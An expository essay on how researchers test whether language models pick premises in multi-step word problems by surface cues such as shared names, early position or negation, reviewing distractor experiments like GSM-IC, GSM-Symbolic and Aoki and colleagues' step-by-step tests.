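# Heuristics and distractors in the multi-step reasoning of language models, and how to test for them

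## Premises, distractors and heuristics in a multi-step problem

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token, or small piece, at a time. On a problem that takes several steps, such models usually do better if they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Each step of the reasoning needs a fact, and a problem often contains more facts than its answer requires, so the model has to choose at every step. It might choose a fact because the answer depends on it, or because of a superficial feature, such as a name that also appears in the question. Researchers who study heuristics and distractors try to determine which of these reasons explains the model's choice.

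*First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024), an experimental study of four language models, including GPT-4, gives a small example: Peggy has 5 apples. Walter has 2 more than Peggy. Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy. Judy has 2 more than Walter. How many apples does Judy have?

The safe way to solve this problem is to work backwards from the question. Judy's number depends on Walter's, Walter's depends on Peggy's, and the text gives Peggy's. This determines which three sentences to use and in what order. The solver starts with 5, then calculates 5 + 2 = 7 and 7 + 2 = 9, without using the sentence about Judy's mother. A solver that instead looks for sentences sharing a name with the question can pick the one about Judy's mother, because it also contains "Judy". It then calculates 5 − 3 = 2, which is correct but irrelevant to Judy's apples.

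Working backward from Judy to Peggy is easy here because each person's number comes from only one sentence, so the route never forks. The route forward from Peggy does fork, because two sentences compare someone with her. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes the same asymmetry in a path-finding puzzle where several paths leave the start and only one ends at the goal. A solver can examine every path from the start or trace the single path back from the goal.

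A premise is a fact in the problem that the model may use in a reasoning step. The Peggy problem has four premises. A distractor is a premise that isn't needed to reach the answer, and in this problem it is the one about Judy's mother. A model's choice of premise is goal-directed if the model chooses it because it lies on a path to the answer. Aoki and colleagues call such choices "rational".

### The minimal solution and the distance to the answer

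A model can calculate how many apples Judy's mother has and still reach the correct answer, 9. Its solution then goes through Peggy, Judy's mother, Walter and Judy, and the step about Judy's mother is unnecessary. The minimal solution is the sequence of premises that reaches the answer with no unnecessary steps, which here is Peggy, Walter, Judy.

Aoki and colleagues define this precisely using a distance to the answer, d, the smallest number of steps that remain given the premises the model has used so far. In their set-up, a step consists of picking one premise and restating it, filling in any number that earlier steps have already produced. A minimal solution is one in which every step lowers d.

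| Step | Minimal solution | d afterwards | Solution with a detour | d afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | | 3 |
| 1 | Peggy has 5 | 2 | Peggy has 5 | 2 |
| 2 | Walter has 5 + 2 = 7 | 1 | Judy's mother has 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Judy has 7 + 2 = 9 | 0 | Walter has 5 + 2 = 7 | 1 |
| 4 | | | Judy has 7 + 2 = 9 | 0 |

The detour leaves d at 2 for one step. A model can also waste a step without using a distractor. If it begins with Walter, it can only repeat that Walter has 2 more than Peggy, because it has not yet written down Peggy's number. So d stays at 3, and the model has to return to Walter after writing down Peggy's number. The sequence Walter, Peggy, Walter takes three steps to reach d = 1, while the minimal solution takes two.

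### Wrong premise or wrong sum

Each step has two parts, selecting facts and deriving a new fact from them, and either can fail without the other. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) uses a separate prompt for each part. The first has a language model select facts from the problem. The second leaves out the question and has the model derive a new fact from the selected facts alone, which is then added to the problem for the next round. A model that writes "Walter has 5 + 2 = 8" has selected the right facts but added them incorrectly, while a model that writes "Judy's mother has 5 − 3 = 2" at that point has calculated correctly from the wrong facts. Aoki and colleagues disregard arithmetic errors and look only at selection.

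Models are usually scored by the final answer, which doesn't separate selection errors from arithmetic errors. The detour in the table ends in a correct 9, so the score doesn't reflect the selection error. A wrong answer may come from arithmetic alone. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested setup and arithmetic separately by giving Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models the same word problems in several forms. For someone who earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes, a model might have to give the amount (10), only the expression 12 × (50/60), or the value of that expression without the story. Without a chain of thought, the models made fewer errors in setting up expressions than in evaluating them. A chain of thought raised accuracy on the bare arithmetic by 58.7 percentage points on average across four models. It added 17.6 points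 on writing expressions with numbers and 6.7 on writing expressions with letters in place of the numbers.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that when accuracy falls on altered versions of a problem, calculation may be to blame rather than reasoning. This warning seems right, but it applies only partly to distractors, because the error rates they plot come from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems without distractors, where setting up the expression involves less choosing than in the Peggy problem. The models are also small and by now old. Still, a drop in accuracy after an irrelevant sentence is added to a problem does not show that the model selected that sentence. One has to check which premises the model used to show that.

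### The three heuristics

A heuristic, in this line of work, is a rule for choosing the next premise from a surface cue, without checking whether the premise leads to the answer. The word has a narrower sense in computer science. In the A* search algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, the heuristic is an estimate of the distance left to the goal, and it steers the search. A shared name estimates nothing of the sort. Aoki and colleagues examined three cues:

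- Name overlap with the question: the model prefers a premise that contains the name of the person in the question. "Judy's mother" is bait for this.
- Early position: the model prefers a premise near the beginning of the problem, whatever its content.
- Negation: the model avoids premises that contain "not".

Unlike the other heuristics, negation leads the model away from a premise. Avoiding negated premises is also sensible in problems of this kind. For example, "Walter doesn't have 2 more apples than Peggy" doesn't determine how many apples Walter has. A model that skips this sentence may be reacting to the negation or may have detected that the sentence is useless, and its behaviour is the same in both cases.

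The position cue has probably weakened since 2024, at least on related tasks. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the one useful document at different positions among twenty and compared accuracy at the best and worst positions. In English, the gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. Position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering. But finding a document differs from picking the premise for the next step of a solution, so these results are at most a reason to expect smaller position effects in multi-step problems.

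### Right answers can hide a heuristic

Heuristics are attractive because they often work. In the Peggy problem, matching on "Judy" also picks out the sentence that says Judy has 2 more than Walter, which is the premise needed for the last step. Without the mother in the problem, name matching can no longer pick a premise that the answer does not need, though it may still pick the sentence about Judy too early.

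*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) documented this on a different task, deciding whether one sentence implies another. A simple rule is to say yes whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. In the models' training set, 2,158 examples supported this rule and 261 contradicted it, so it was right about nine times in ten. But the rule is invalid, since by it "The actor was paid by the judge" would imply "The actor paid the judge". The paper tested four models on new examples, half of them in conflict with rules like this one. All four were almost always right when the rules gave the correct answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when the rules gave the wrong one. Guessing would have given 50%.

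The word "not" can be a similar cue. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) examined a test in which the model picks which of two assumptions makes an argument work. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, reached 77%, three points below untrained people. But when only one of the two options contained "not", picking that option was right 61% of the time, and other words gave similar hints. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each argument with the claim negated and the correct option switched, so the hints no longer favored either option. BERT's best score fell to 53%, where chance is 50%. BERT's results aren't evidence about current models, but the method still holds. To detect a heuristic, researchers need problems in which following the cue gives the wrong answer.

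*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. A model that answers "drive" may have taken this into account, or it may simply favour driving in walk-or-drive questions. The study therefore pairs each question with a nearly identical one that lacks the hidden requirement, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card, and checks whether the answer changes. On 100 such pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 made practically no mistakes where the requirement applied. Where it did not apply, the model still chose the cautious option in 18% of trials, compared with about 10% for human raters.

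The matching counterpart to the Judy problem would be one in which Judy has 2 more apples than her mother. A model that has only learned to skip premises about relatives solves the original problem but fails this one.

### Lookahead

The distance d measures how much work remains. A separate number, the lookahead L, measures how hard the next choice is. It comes from *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which treats a chain of simple deductions as a path through a graph, so that "if Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded" becomes an arrow from one point to another. The Peggy problem becomes three arrows: Peggy to Walter, Peggy to Judy's mother, and Walter to Judy.

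*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains how to calculate the measure, L, using breadth-first search. This search explores a graph in rounds, first covering everything one arrow from the start, then everything two arrows away, and so on. L is the number of rounds it takes to know which next step leads to the goal. The search can stop when it reaches the goal, or earlier if every path still open runs through the same first step.

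After the model writes down that Peggy has 5 apples, round one reaches Walter and Judy's mother. Neither is Judy, so the choice is still undecided. Round two reaches Judy through Walter, so L = 2, and d is also 2. One step later, at Walter, L and d are both 1.

The two numbers agree only because the problem is tiny. In an unbranched chain of 100 steps, where each person's number leads to exactly one other person's, d is 100 at the start and L is 1, because there is only one way to go. Bachmann and Nagarajan call following the only available arrow the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary signals. If the start of this chain also has one dead end, a mother whose number of apples affects nothing else, d is still 100 but L becomes 2, because the dead end has run out by round two. If the mother instead heads a line of k relatives,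 each with a number that depends on the one before, L rises to k + 1, up to a ceiling of d. (The original formula of Saparov and colleagues takes the length of the right path or of the longest wrong one, whichever is smaller, so it gives k here. It does not count the extra round in which the search finds that the dead end has ended.) A long right path therefore makes the choice hard for a forward search only if there is also a long wrong path.

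Using L assumes that the model searches forward from what it already has. A model that works back from Judy meets no forks, so the difficulty it faces is d, the number of links between Judy and the last number on the page. Whether d or L should predict mistakes therefore depends on how the model searches for the path, which can't be determined from the problem alone.

### Whether a cue matters and whether the model checks

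Experiments with distractors can address two questions, which papers do not always separate. The first is whether a surface cue changes the model's choice. Testing this requires a matched baseline, which is the same problem with a distractor that lacks the cue. For example, the distractor could be about Zoe instead of Judy's mother. If the model uses the premise about Judy's mother more often than the one about Zoe, the shared name affected its choice.

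The other question is whether the model also checks that a premise lies on a path to the answer. The baseline comparison cannot settle this, because a model might check the path and still favour the premise about Judy's mother, or it might ignore the name and pick a premise at random.

The car-wash study shows both influences. It varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven models and measured how strongly each preferred walking. The preference fell with distance along much the same curve whether or not the car had to come along. The requirement shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, but distance still had an influence where it should not have mattered. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in every phrasing of the car-wash question, apparently because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Marking only its answers would have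 credited it with checking whether the car was needed, but its curve shows no sign of that check.

Aoki and colleagues report that cues often drew their models to distractors, and that the models chose distractors more often when many steps remained. This is direct evidence that the cues had an effect, but it is much harder to establish whether the models improved near the end because they had begun to check the path.

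## Experiments that add one distractor to a problem

A simple way to test whether a cue affects a model is to add one sentence that carries the cue and see what changes. Researchers first did this with reading comprehension, in 2017, when Robin Jia and Percy Liang took questions about Wikipedia passages and added a sentence to each passage that resembled the question but didn't answer it. For a question about which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, the added sentence gave the jersey number of a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a model that had correctly answered John Elway switched to Jeff Dean. The average score of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

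Those models only had to find a phrase in a passage. Later experiments added distractors to word problems that take several steps.

### Accuracy with an irrelevant sentence

GSM-IC ("grade-school math with irrelevant context"), a test that Shi and colleagues released in 2023, adds one sentence with no bearing on the answer to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Of the problems that the tested models could solve in their original form, they solved no more than 18% with every kind of irrelevant sentence. This measure is strict because a problem doesn't count as solved if the model fails with even one kind of sentence.

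Newer models handle such sentences much better. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) followed the GSM-IC recipe, in which the irrelevant sentence fits the story and reuses a name from the problem. The comparison that best isolates the sentence's effect uses two versions of each problem, both with fresh numbers but only one with the extra sentence. In English, the sentence lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 92.8% to 88.0%, DeepSeek V3's from 92.7% to 89.7%, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 94.4% to 93.2%. The study ran GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro at their lowest thinking settings, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the current effect in English is probably even smaller.

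Results vary more in other languages. In the same comparison in Twi, a Ghanaian language, DeepSeek V3's score fell by 9.9 points but GPT-5's by only 0.6. In *BanglaMATH*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) report that distracting sentences easily misled Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on problems in Bangla. Their prompt asked for the answer without any written steps, which makes the test harder.

Accuracy drops much more when the distractor seems to call for a calculation. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a set of problems with such distractors, called NoOp for "no operation". In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, since the smaller kiwis still count, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five and answered 185.

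GPT-4o scored 63.1% on these problems, compared with 94.9% without the extra clause. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers), fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. The drop of up to 65% that the paper highlights comes from the small model Phi-3-mini, which scored 83.7% on GSM8K and 18.0% on NoOp.

A NoOp problem is longer than the original, it contains an extra number, and the wording around that number suggests an operation. Any of these could lower accuracy, so the comparison is not enough to support Mirzadeh and colleagues' suggestion that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

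Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, tested them separately. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released the NoOp problems, so Qu and Gomes had Claude Opus 4.7 propose new clauses and picked among them by hand. They also wrote two matched baselines, one that adds a neutral clause with the same number as the NoOp clause and one that adds a neutral clause with no number. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models wrote out their reasoning.

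| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no number | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Neutral, with the number | −5.2 | −7.6 | −2.1 |
| NoOp | −17.1 | −30.3 | −15.6 |

An extra clause by itself barely lowered scores. Adding a number to the clause lowered them by roughly another 2 to 7 points, and wording that suggests a calculation lowered them by a further 12 to 23. Most of the drop therefore comes from what the clause seems to mean, which doesn't fit well with the idea that models react only to repeated words or stray numbers. But the results don't show that models check relevance, as "smaller than average" may simply be a cue for subtraction.

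The size of the drop also depends on who writes the distractors. Gemma-2-9B lost 57 points on the original NoOp set and 30 on the rebuilt one. The prompts differed too, since Mirzadeh and colleagues included eight worked examples and Qu and Gomes included none, but either way a model does not have one fixed NoOp score. When Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) added harmless details to GSM8K problems in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, GPT-4o's score did not fall and o1-preview lost only two problems out of 56. Their example describes a woman who eats omelets as "a fitness enthusiast", but it also tells the solver to consider how many eggs she eats a day and how many weeks there are, which is closer to a hint than a distractor.

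These accuracy figures don't measure how often a model used the distractor. Llama-3.3-70B got about 1,100 of the 5,000 rebuilt NoOp problems wrong. Qu and Gomes analysed 720 of these wrong solutions, so at least that many contained a number found only in the distractor. The remaining errors may have had other causes.

### Counting how often a model uses the distractor

Aoki and colleagues directly counted how often models used the distractor and compared every cue with a baseline distractor. They tested Google's PaLM2, Meta's Llama2-13B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions from 2023 and early 2024.

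For the first half of the experiment they adapted 76 problems from GSM8K. They chose problems with a single named person and replaced the pronouns with the name. In one of them, James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, each of 60 meters, and the question asks for James's weekly total. Each problem then received one distractor, in four versions:

- Baseline: a copy of a sentence from the problem with a stranger's name and new numbers, such as "Alice decides to run 6 sprints 2 times a week", placed anywhere except at the beginning.
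- Name overlap: the same kind of sentence in the same place, but about "James's mother", or about James's father, son or neighborhood.
- Early position: the baseline distractor, moved closer to the beginning.
- Negation: a sentence such as "James doesn't have 4 apples".

The second half used artificial problems like the one about Peggy and Judy. Four sentences form a chain. The first gives one person's number, and each of the others compares the next person with the one before. The distractor compares a fifth person with someone in the chain. To create name overlap, the distractor instead uses a relative or the neighborhood of the person in the question. The sentences appear in random order. The published percentages are consistent with sets of 300 problems.

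The prompt included four worked examples of minimal solutions. A program then checked whether a model had used the distractor. On GSM8K it searched the written solution for the distractor's numbers, and on the artificial problems it searched for the name of the distractor's subject. This check covers the whole solution and doesn't record the step at which the model used the distractor. Aoki and colleagues measured that in a separate experiment.

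The table gives the percentage of problems in which each model used the distractor.

| Problems and distractor | PaLM2 | Llama2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, baseline | 18.4 | 43.2 | 35.5 | 21.1 |
| GSM8K, name overlap | 57.9 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 35.5 |
| GSM8K, early position | 19.7 | 50.0 | 36.8 | 22.4 |
| GSM8K, negation | 17.1 | 14.5 | 22.4 | 21.1 |
| Artificial, baseline | 10.3 | 32.6 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
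| Artificial, name overlap | 42.3 | 67.7 | 15.0 | 0.01 |
| Artificial, early position | 12.0 | 33.0 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
| Artificial, negation | 4.3 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Aoki and colleagues predicted rates above the baseline for name overlap and early position, and below it for negation. They conclude that the models, on average, tend to rely on all three heuristics. The evidence is good for name overlap but much weaker for early position and negation.

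### How far the numbers support each heuristic

Name overlap raised distractor use in all four models on GSM8K. In PaLM2 the rate rose from 18.4% to 57.9% (from 14 problems to 44), which chance can't plausibly explain. The increases in Llama2 and GPT-3.5 were also large.

GPT-4's increase from 21.1% to 35.5% is less certain, because it is a rise from 16 problems to 27, out of 76. If the two results came from separate sets of 76 problems, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. But the problems are the same with one sentence changed, so a proper test needs the number that switched in each direction, which can't be worked out from the totals. If 11 problems switched towards the distractor and none away from it, the effect would be clear. If 20 switched towards it and 9 away, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

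On the artificial problems, the name effect appeared in only two of the four models, PaLM2 and Llama2, which used the distractor far more often when it shared the name. GPT-3.5 used it less often, 15.0% of the time compared with 21.0%, though that decrease is small enough to be chance. GPT-4 almost never used any distractor. Its reported rate of 0.01% is probably a misprint, since one problem out of 300 would be 0.33%.

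Moving the distractor earlier changed the GSM8K results by one problem each for PaLM2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and by about five for Llama2. (Llama2's baseline of 43.2% doesn't match any whole number of problems out of 76. The nearest is 33, or 43.4%.) The only large position effect in the table is for GPT-3.5 on the artificial problems, where the rate went from 21.0% to 49.0%. The test may also be too weak to reveal much, because the distractor moved closer to the beginning but not necessarily to the first sentence, and a school problem has only a few sentences.

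The effect of negating the distractor varied by model and dataset. On the artificial problems, GPT-3.5 stopped using the distractor when it contained "not", while Llama2 used it more often (41.7% compared with 32.6%). On GSM8K, Llama2 and GPT-3.5 used negated distractors much less often, PaLM2 used them in one fewer problem, and GPT-4's rate didn't change.

The GSM8K version doesn't isolate the effect of negation. "James doesn't have 4 apples" differs from a sentence about Alice's sprints in its subject, verb and the object it counts. A model might ignore the apples sentence because apples have nothing to do with running. The sentence also names James, and that name cue should make the model more likely to use it. A better baseline would be "James has 4 apples", which differs only in the negation.

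Detecting distractors by their numbers can also produce false alarms. Aoki and colleagues made the new numbers by multiplying the old ones by 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 or 2 and rounding down. Multiplying 3 by 1.2 and rounding down gives 3 again, in which case a correct solution would contain the distractor's number. A doubled number might also match an intermediate result. This may partly explain why GPT-4's baseline rate was 21.1% on GSM8K, where the program looked for numbers, and zero on the artificial problems, where it looked for names. Such false alarms should affect the baseline and the name-overlap version about equally, so the difference between them is still informative, but the rates themselves are probably too high. A model that mentions the distractor only to dismiss it may also count as having used it.

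### Whether the models copied the worked examples

A model might use "Judy's mother" because it learned to do so from the worked examples in the prompt. In one of the original examples for the artificial problems, the question is about Yvonne and the solution includes a step about Yvonne's son. In another, the question is about Kevin and the solution leaves out Kevin's friend.

Aoki and colleagues checked this by rewriting the examples to encourage each heuristic. For name overlap, the new solutions went through relatives of the person in the question, for instance from Dave's mother to Dave's father to Dave. If the models were copying the examples, they should have used the distractor more often. PaLM2's rate barely changed, from 42.3% to 41.0%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 15.0% to 11.7%. Llama2 did follow the examples, and its rate rose from 67.7% to 82.0% for name overlap and from 33.0% to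 93.3% for early position, where the examples listed the needed facts first.

Aoki and colleagues report no significant change in the three models other than Llama2. This is mostly right, but GPT-3.5's use of early distractors fell from 49.0% to 35.0%, too large a change to put down to chance. Copying the examples would have raised this rate, so copying doesn't explain the fall, but the fall suggests that the choice of examples can change the rates considerably.

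The check also omits the more informative test, which is to remove all relatives from the examples and see whether the effect disappears. That would test whether the examples caused the effect, while adding relatives tests only whether it can grow.

### Using a distractor without getting the answer wrong

Calculating how far James's mother runs is a wasted step, but it doesn't have to affect James's total. The next table compares the name-overlap version of the 76 GSM8K problems with the baseline.

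| | Change in problems where the model used the distractor | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM2 | +30 | −4 |
| Llama2 | about +20 | +3 |
| GPT-3.5 | +24 | −13 |
| GPT-4 | +11 | −1 |

GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 85.5% to 84.2%, although it used the distractor in 11 more problems. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 64.5%. PaLM2 had the largest increase in distractor use but lost only four correct answers, so accuracy alone doesn't show how much a shared name affects it.

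Accuracy can also fall when a model doesn't appear to use the distractor. On the artificial problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.7% at baseline to 94.0% with name overlap, a loss of about 14 problems out of 300, while its measured distractor use stayed almost at zero. The program may have missed some cases of distractor use, or the distractor may have disturbed the arithmetic. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report both arithmetic errors and errors in choosing the path in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*

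GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro lose little accuracy on GSM-IC-style problems, so irrelevant sentences rarely make their answers wrong. But these results don't measure how often the models take an unnecessary step before answering correctly.

### Shared letters or shared meaning

Aoki and colleagues treat the name cue as superficial, a matter of the same word appearing in two places, but "James's mother" also refers to someone in James's family. A story about James is more likely to involve his mother than a stranger like Alice, so a model that chose facts by meaning could also prefer the sentence about the mother. The baseline doesn't rule this out, because replacing "Alice" with "James's mother" changes the wording and the relationship at the same time.

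One can reply that a preference for relatives would still be a heuristic. Being related to James doesn't put a fact on the path to the answer, and a model that checked the path would skip it either way. That is true, but it leaves open which cue the model responds to, and two controls could find out:

- A shared name without kinship: "The shop on Judy Street has 3 fewer apples than Peggy."
- Kinship without a shared name: every version of the problem begins by saying that Carol is Judy's mother and Zoe is a visitor, and the distractor is then about either Carol or Zoe.

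If only the repeated word matters, the model should be drawn to the shop and not to Carol. If only the relationship matters, the reverse should happen. Aoki and colleagues already have data that could give a rough answer, because some of their distractors are about a person's neighborhood rather than a relative, but their results combine all four phrases.

Two studies separate wording from meaning in other tasks. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) puts related text, irrelevant text or random tokens before simple factual completions, such as the language people speak in Argentina. In most of the models, irrelevant and random text slightly lowered the score of the correct answer. Related text could raise it. Llama-3.1-8B's top completions for Argentina were words like "love" and "football", but after a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian, they shifted to "Spanish" and "Spain".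 This example shows that related text can help a model even when it doesn't contain the answer, but it doesn't fully separate the effects of wording and meaning, because the sentence about Russia repeats the word "language".

The baselines of Qu and Gomes come closer to the control missing from the name experiment, but they test numbers instead of names. They keep the distractor's number and change only how the clause describes it, and most of the drop in accuracy then disappears. By analogy, kinship might account for a good part of the name effect, but measuring how much would require a test with names.

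### Whether it is reasonable to use every fact

People usually mention facts because they matter, and schoolbook problems rarely contain a number that the solver doesn't need. A reader who assumes that every stated fact is relevant will look for a way to use the five small kiwis. On this view, the models misinterpret the question but don't necessarily reason badly.

Some NoOp problems do invite this. In one, the solver must find how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". At $9 a loaf and $3 a muffin the difference is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. The "if" makes the donation sound like a condition, and a person might wonder why it is there. In another problem, the solver must find what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year.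 The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. This mistake is harder to excuse, because the question includes the word "now" and the listed prices are current.

The objection is weaker against the name effect. The baseline distractor about Alice is also a stated fact, so a model that tries to use every fact should use it as often as the one about James's mother. Trying to use every fact could explain why PaLM2 used the baseline distractor in 14 problems, but not why the number rose to 44. Explaining the rise would also require that facts about a mother seem more relevant than facts about a stranger, which is the objection from meaning again.

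All four worked examples given to the models for GSM8K also contain a fact that the solution doesn't use. In one, the question is how many pages Julie has left to read, and the text includes the fact that her mother makes $18 an hour. Even with this example in its prompt, PaLM2 still used the distractor in 58% of the name-overlap problems.

Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information is a more direct control, and it improved accuracy in the GSM-IC experiments. Some of the errors therefore probably came from assuming that every fact matters, although the instruction might also make a model more careful in general. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead put eight solved NoOp problems in the prompt, each with a solution that ignored the extra clause. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. These are small models, and they had to infer from examples that the clause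 should be ignored, so the result doesn't contradict the one from GSM-IC.

To apply this control to the name effect, one would run the baseline and name-overlap problems both with and without the warning. If the warning reduced distractor use but left the gap between James's mother and Alice unchanged, the gap couldn't be due to the models treating every fact as relevant. If the gap closed, the models had probably been treating James's mother as a possible subject of the question.

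## Experiments that record the choice at every step

Counting distractors over a whole solution shows whether a model used one, but not when, or whether the model later returned to the correct reasoning. To find out, researchers compare each step the model writes with the minimal solution.

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, did this with short logical proofs. Their test, PrOntoQA, builds problems from chains of invented categories. In one problem, the rules include "Every impus is a dumpus" and "Every dumpus is not hot", Alex is a zumpus, and the model has to work out whether Alex is hot. The invented words keep the model from relying on general knowledge. When a category also has a property of its own, as in "Wumpuses are opaque", the model has to choose between stating the property and moving on to the next category.

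Each problem also contains a rule about an unrelated category, in this case "Every yumpus is hot". Without such a rule, OpenAI's InstructGPT got almost every answer right, but it could have done so without a proof, by finding the only rule that mentioned "hot" and checking whether that rule contained "not".

### Valid steps in the wrong direction

A program translates each sentence of the model's proof into logic and classifies the step in three ways:

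- A step is valid if it follows from the rules and the facts so far.
- It is atomic if it applies exactly one rule, without skipping anything.
- It is misleading if it starts from facts in the correct proof but reaches a conclusion outside it.

Suppose a model must prove that Fae the cat is not herbivorous, and it has already established that Fae is a carnivore. As the next step, "Fae is a mammal" is valid, atomic and misleading. It is true, but the proof doesn't need it. Only the step that leaves the correct proof counts as misleading, not later steps on the same detour.

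Saparov and He tested several versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT on 400 problems per condition, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Only the best model, a 2022 version of InstructGPT, did better than chance. On five-step problems with invented categories, about 93% of its steps were valid. In each incorrect proof, they looked for the first step that was invalid, skipped an inference, or left the correct path. For the best model, this was usually a valid step that skipped nothing but left the correct path. For smaller models, it was more often an invalid step or one that skipped an inference.

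The first departure matters because it can cause later errors. In the problem about Alex, InstructGPT correctly derived "Alex is a dumpus". The next step should have used the rule that dumpuses are not hot, but the model moved on to the next category, vumpus, and then to numpus, where the chain of rules ends. It then used a rule that was not in the problem, "Numpuses are jompuses", which led back to zumpus, and it concluded that Alex is feisty and answered "True". Counting invalid steps would place the error at the invented rule, but the proof went wrong two steps earlier, at vumpus.

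This mistake happened with one step left, even though the correct rule shared the word "hot" with the question. The other failed problem that Saparov and He print goes wrong at the same place. Their design may encourage this mistake, because moving on to the next category is correct at every step except the last, where a model that always moves on will overshoot. Two examples are too few to estimate a rate, but they are reason to doubt that choices near the answer are always easy.

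### How often the models recovered

InstructGPT sometimes returned to the correct proof after a misleading step, since some of its correct proofs contained such steps. Saparov and He counted how many steps the model took to return, and found that a return became less likely the longer it stayed off the correct proof. They give no single recovery rate.

Two attempts to improve recovery, each tested on 100 problems, produced gains too small to distinguish from chance. With a single proof per problem, 54.5% of proofs were correct. Sampling 40 proofs per problem and choosing the one with the most support gave 56%, and using worked examples that showed a search going down a wrong path and backing out gave 55%. On problems that the model got wrong, it often gave the incorrect proof a higher probability than the correct one, which explains why more samples didn't help.

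These results show that a model can reason validly and still choose the wrong premise. They don't show what attracted it to that premise, because the problems didn't have a cue planted at each choice. The errors are also grouped by type rather than by distance to the answer.

### One cued distractor for each step

Aoki and colleagues designed their main experiment to measure how a cue's influence changes with the distance to the answer, d. They used artificial problems whose shortest solution takes five steps and in which each person's number depends on the previous person's. The table shows an example with the question "How many apples does Judy have?"

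| Step | d before and after | Correct premise | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 → 4 | Peggy has 5 | |
| 2 | 4 → 3 | Walter, compared with Peggy | Judy's mother, compared with Peggy |
| 3 | 3 → 2 | Carol, compared with Walter | Judy's father, compared with Walter |
| 4 | 2 → 1 | Dave, compared with Carol | Judy's son, compared with Carol |
| 5 | 1 → 0 | Judy, compared with Dave | Zoe, compared with Dave |

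At steps 2 to 4, the correct premise and its distractor both mention the person from the previous step. The model can calculate either one, and both look like natural continuations. The distractor also contains a cue, here Judy's name. Every step has its own distractor because Aoki and colleagues saw no practical way to write one that would be equally tempting at every step.

They made 300 problems to test the name cue and another 300 to test early position. They left out negation because a model that avoids negated distractors would make the same choices as one that checks the path. In the early-position problems, the distractors come before the correct premises.

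The experiment uses teacher forcing, which means the model receives a correct partial solution and the researchers record only its next step. The prompt for testing step 3, for example, contains the problem followed by "Peggy has 5 apples" and "Walter has 5 + 2 = 7 apples". The correct choice is to continue with Carol, and Judy's father is the distractor. The prompt for step 4 then includes the correct step about Carol, whatever the model chose at step 3.

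Aoki and colleagues summarise the choices at each step with the distractor ratio:

r = distractor choices / (distractor choices + correct choices)

Suppose on 300 problems a model takes the distractor 150 times, the correct premise 120 times and something else 30 times. Then r = 150 / 270, or about 0.56. A model with no preference between the two premises would have an r of 0.5, the chance level. An r above 0.5 means the model takes the distractor more often than the correct premise.

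### Three points on each curve

The analysis leaves out the last step because the correct premise there is about Judy herself. A model that only matches names would choose it, so a correct choice would not show that the model had checked anything. The analysis also leaves out the first step, where there is no previous person for a distractor to share and only one sentence gives a number without comparing two people. This leaves steps 2, 3 and 4, or three points on each curve.

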